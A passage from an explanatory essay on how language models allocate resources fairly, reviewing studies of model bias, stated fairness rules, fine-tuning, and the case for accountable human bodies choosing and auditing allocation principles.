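The first gap is roughly what a luck egalitarian would recommend, because leaving a job to look for a better one is a gamble. The second is hard to defend on the same grounds. Quitting a job is usually a freer choice than drinking, so a luck egalitarian could well give more to the drinker than to the person who quit. The models seem to have responded to blame rather than responsibility. The extra money for treatment might reward effort or reflect a prediction that the money would do more good, but the experiment doesn't establish which.

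Lukk notes that the ranking matches surveys of whom Western publics consider deserving, but he doesn't see this match as a reason to want the ranking. He didn't have people divide the money among the same requests, so the models may be harsher or more lenient than the public.

His requests describe how people came to need money, but nobody had earned the $10,000. A direct comparison with the 60-country experiment would put a model in the spectator's place and use its repeated choices to classify it as egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian, in the sense Preuss and colleagues use for people. No published study seems to have done this.

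Without such a test, we know little about how a model would divide the 20 units among Ana, Ben and Cara. Nobody worked for the pirates' treasure or the three objects, and Tencent's workers differed in ability but not in measured effort, so desert and luck egalitarianism hardly apply to these problems. The studies do show how models balance the total against equality and envy, but that balance changes with the role, the wording and the list of options. One prompt is therefore not enough to call any of these models utilitarian or egalitarian.

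### Who should choose the principle, and how to convey it

The simplest remedy is to state the rule. When Cookson and colleagues defined the envy standard mathematically, the models came closer to it than when they were asked for fairness, but they still moved towards the largest total as people's values diverged. The researchers then presented the same task as a number puzzle, with no mention of fairness or of people sharing goods. GPT-4o and Gemini now followed the standard much more consistently, while Claude still favoured the largest total. A vaguer instruction had less effect in Hosseini and Khanna's study, where prompts cast the model as someone who cared about minimising inequality. GPT-4o produced the most equal division only about 17 per cent of the time, and the other models did so less often.

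A rule this exact may not need a language model to apply it. The fewest-questions rule, for example, takes one line of code. Cookson and colleagues suggest using the model to interpret people's descriptions, for instance to detect that two objects are substitutes or that somebody has probably mistyped a value, and an ordinary algorithm to calculate the allocation.

This works less well when the interpretation itself requires a moral judgment. A program can credit Cara with the others' average hours, but somebody has to decide who was "unable to work". If a model decides this from a letter about drinking, the blame that Lukk measured can influence how it interprets the term. The rule therefore has to define such terms too, and claimants must be able to appeal to a person.

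Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples, is supposed to teach it judgments that are hard to write down. Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their participants' answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, but mostly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40 per cent. The researchers blame the small dataset, and a larger one might well give better results.

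Even with more data, fine-tuning can't resolve disagreements between people, and an allocator has to give one answer. A model that copies the majority's judgments favors the majority, as DeepMind's redistribution rule did, and also copies its mistakes. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a narrow task where the responsible body has already chosen the principle and can supply cases it has decided.

That body might be a hospital board, a legislature or an elected committee. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that models can advise such a body but "cannot legitimate a distribution simply by recommending it". He sees some promise in the advice because a model has learned from the writings of rich and poor people without being either, so it may raise objections that a committee of similar people would miss. But he also points out that deciding whose writings should count for more in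 training is a political choice, and that asking a model what poor tenants would say does not replace consulting them.

Accountable bodies also make mistakes, as OPTN's lung committee did with blood type O. But because its points came from a published formula, analysts could trace the fault to one curve and replace it. If a hospital had asked a language model to rank the patients, it would have had no curve to correct. Consultation takes time, and a small charity may not be able to hold one before it divides a few thousand dollars. It could at least write down its rule and let applicants see it.

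An organization that uses a model to read applications also has to check that the model follows the rule. Neuman proposes switching the labels on groups while keeping their circumstances the same, and using invented groups so that familiar associations can't affect the answer. The tests should not be too obvious. When Lukk's requests differed only in the claimant's name, the typical model divided the money equally every time, but the average gap between white claimants and others rose from $36 to $121 when the requests also told different stories. A college could change the postcode or remove the fee waiver in copies of past applications, submit them in ordinary batches, and compare the decisions.
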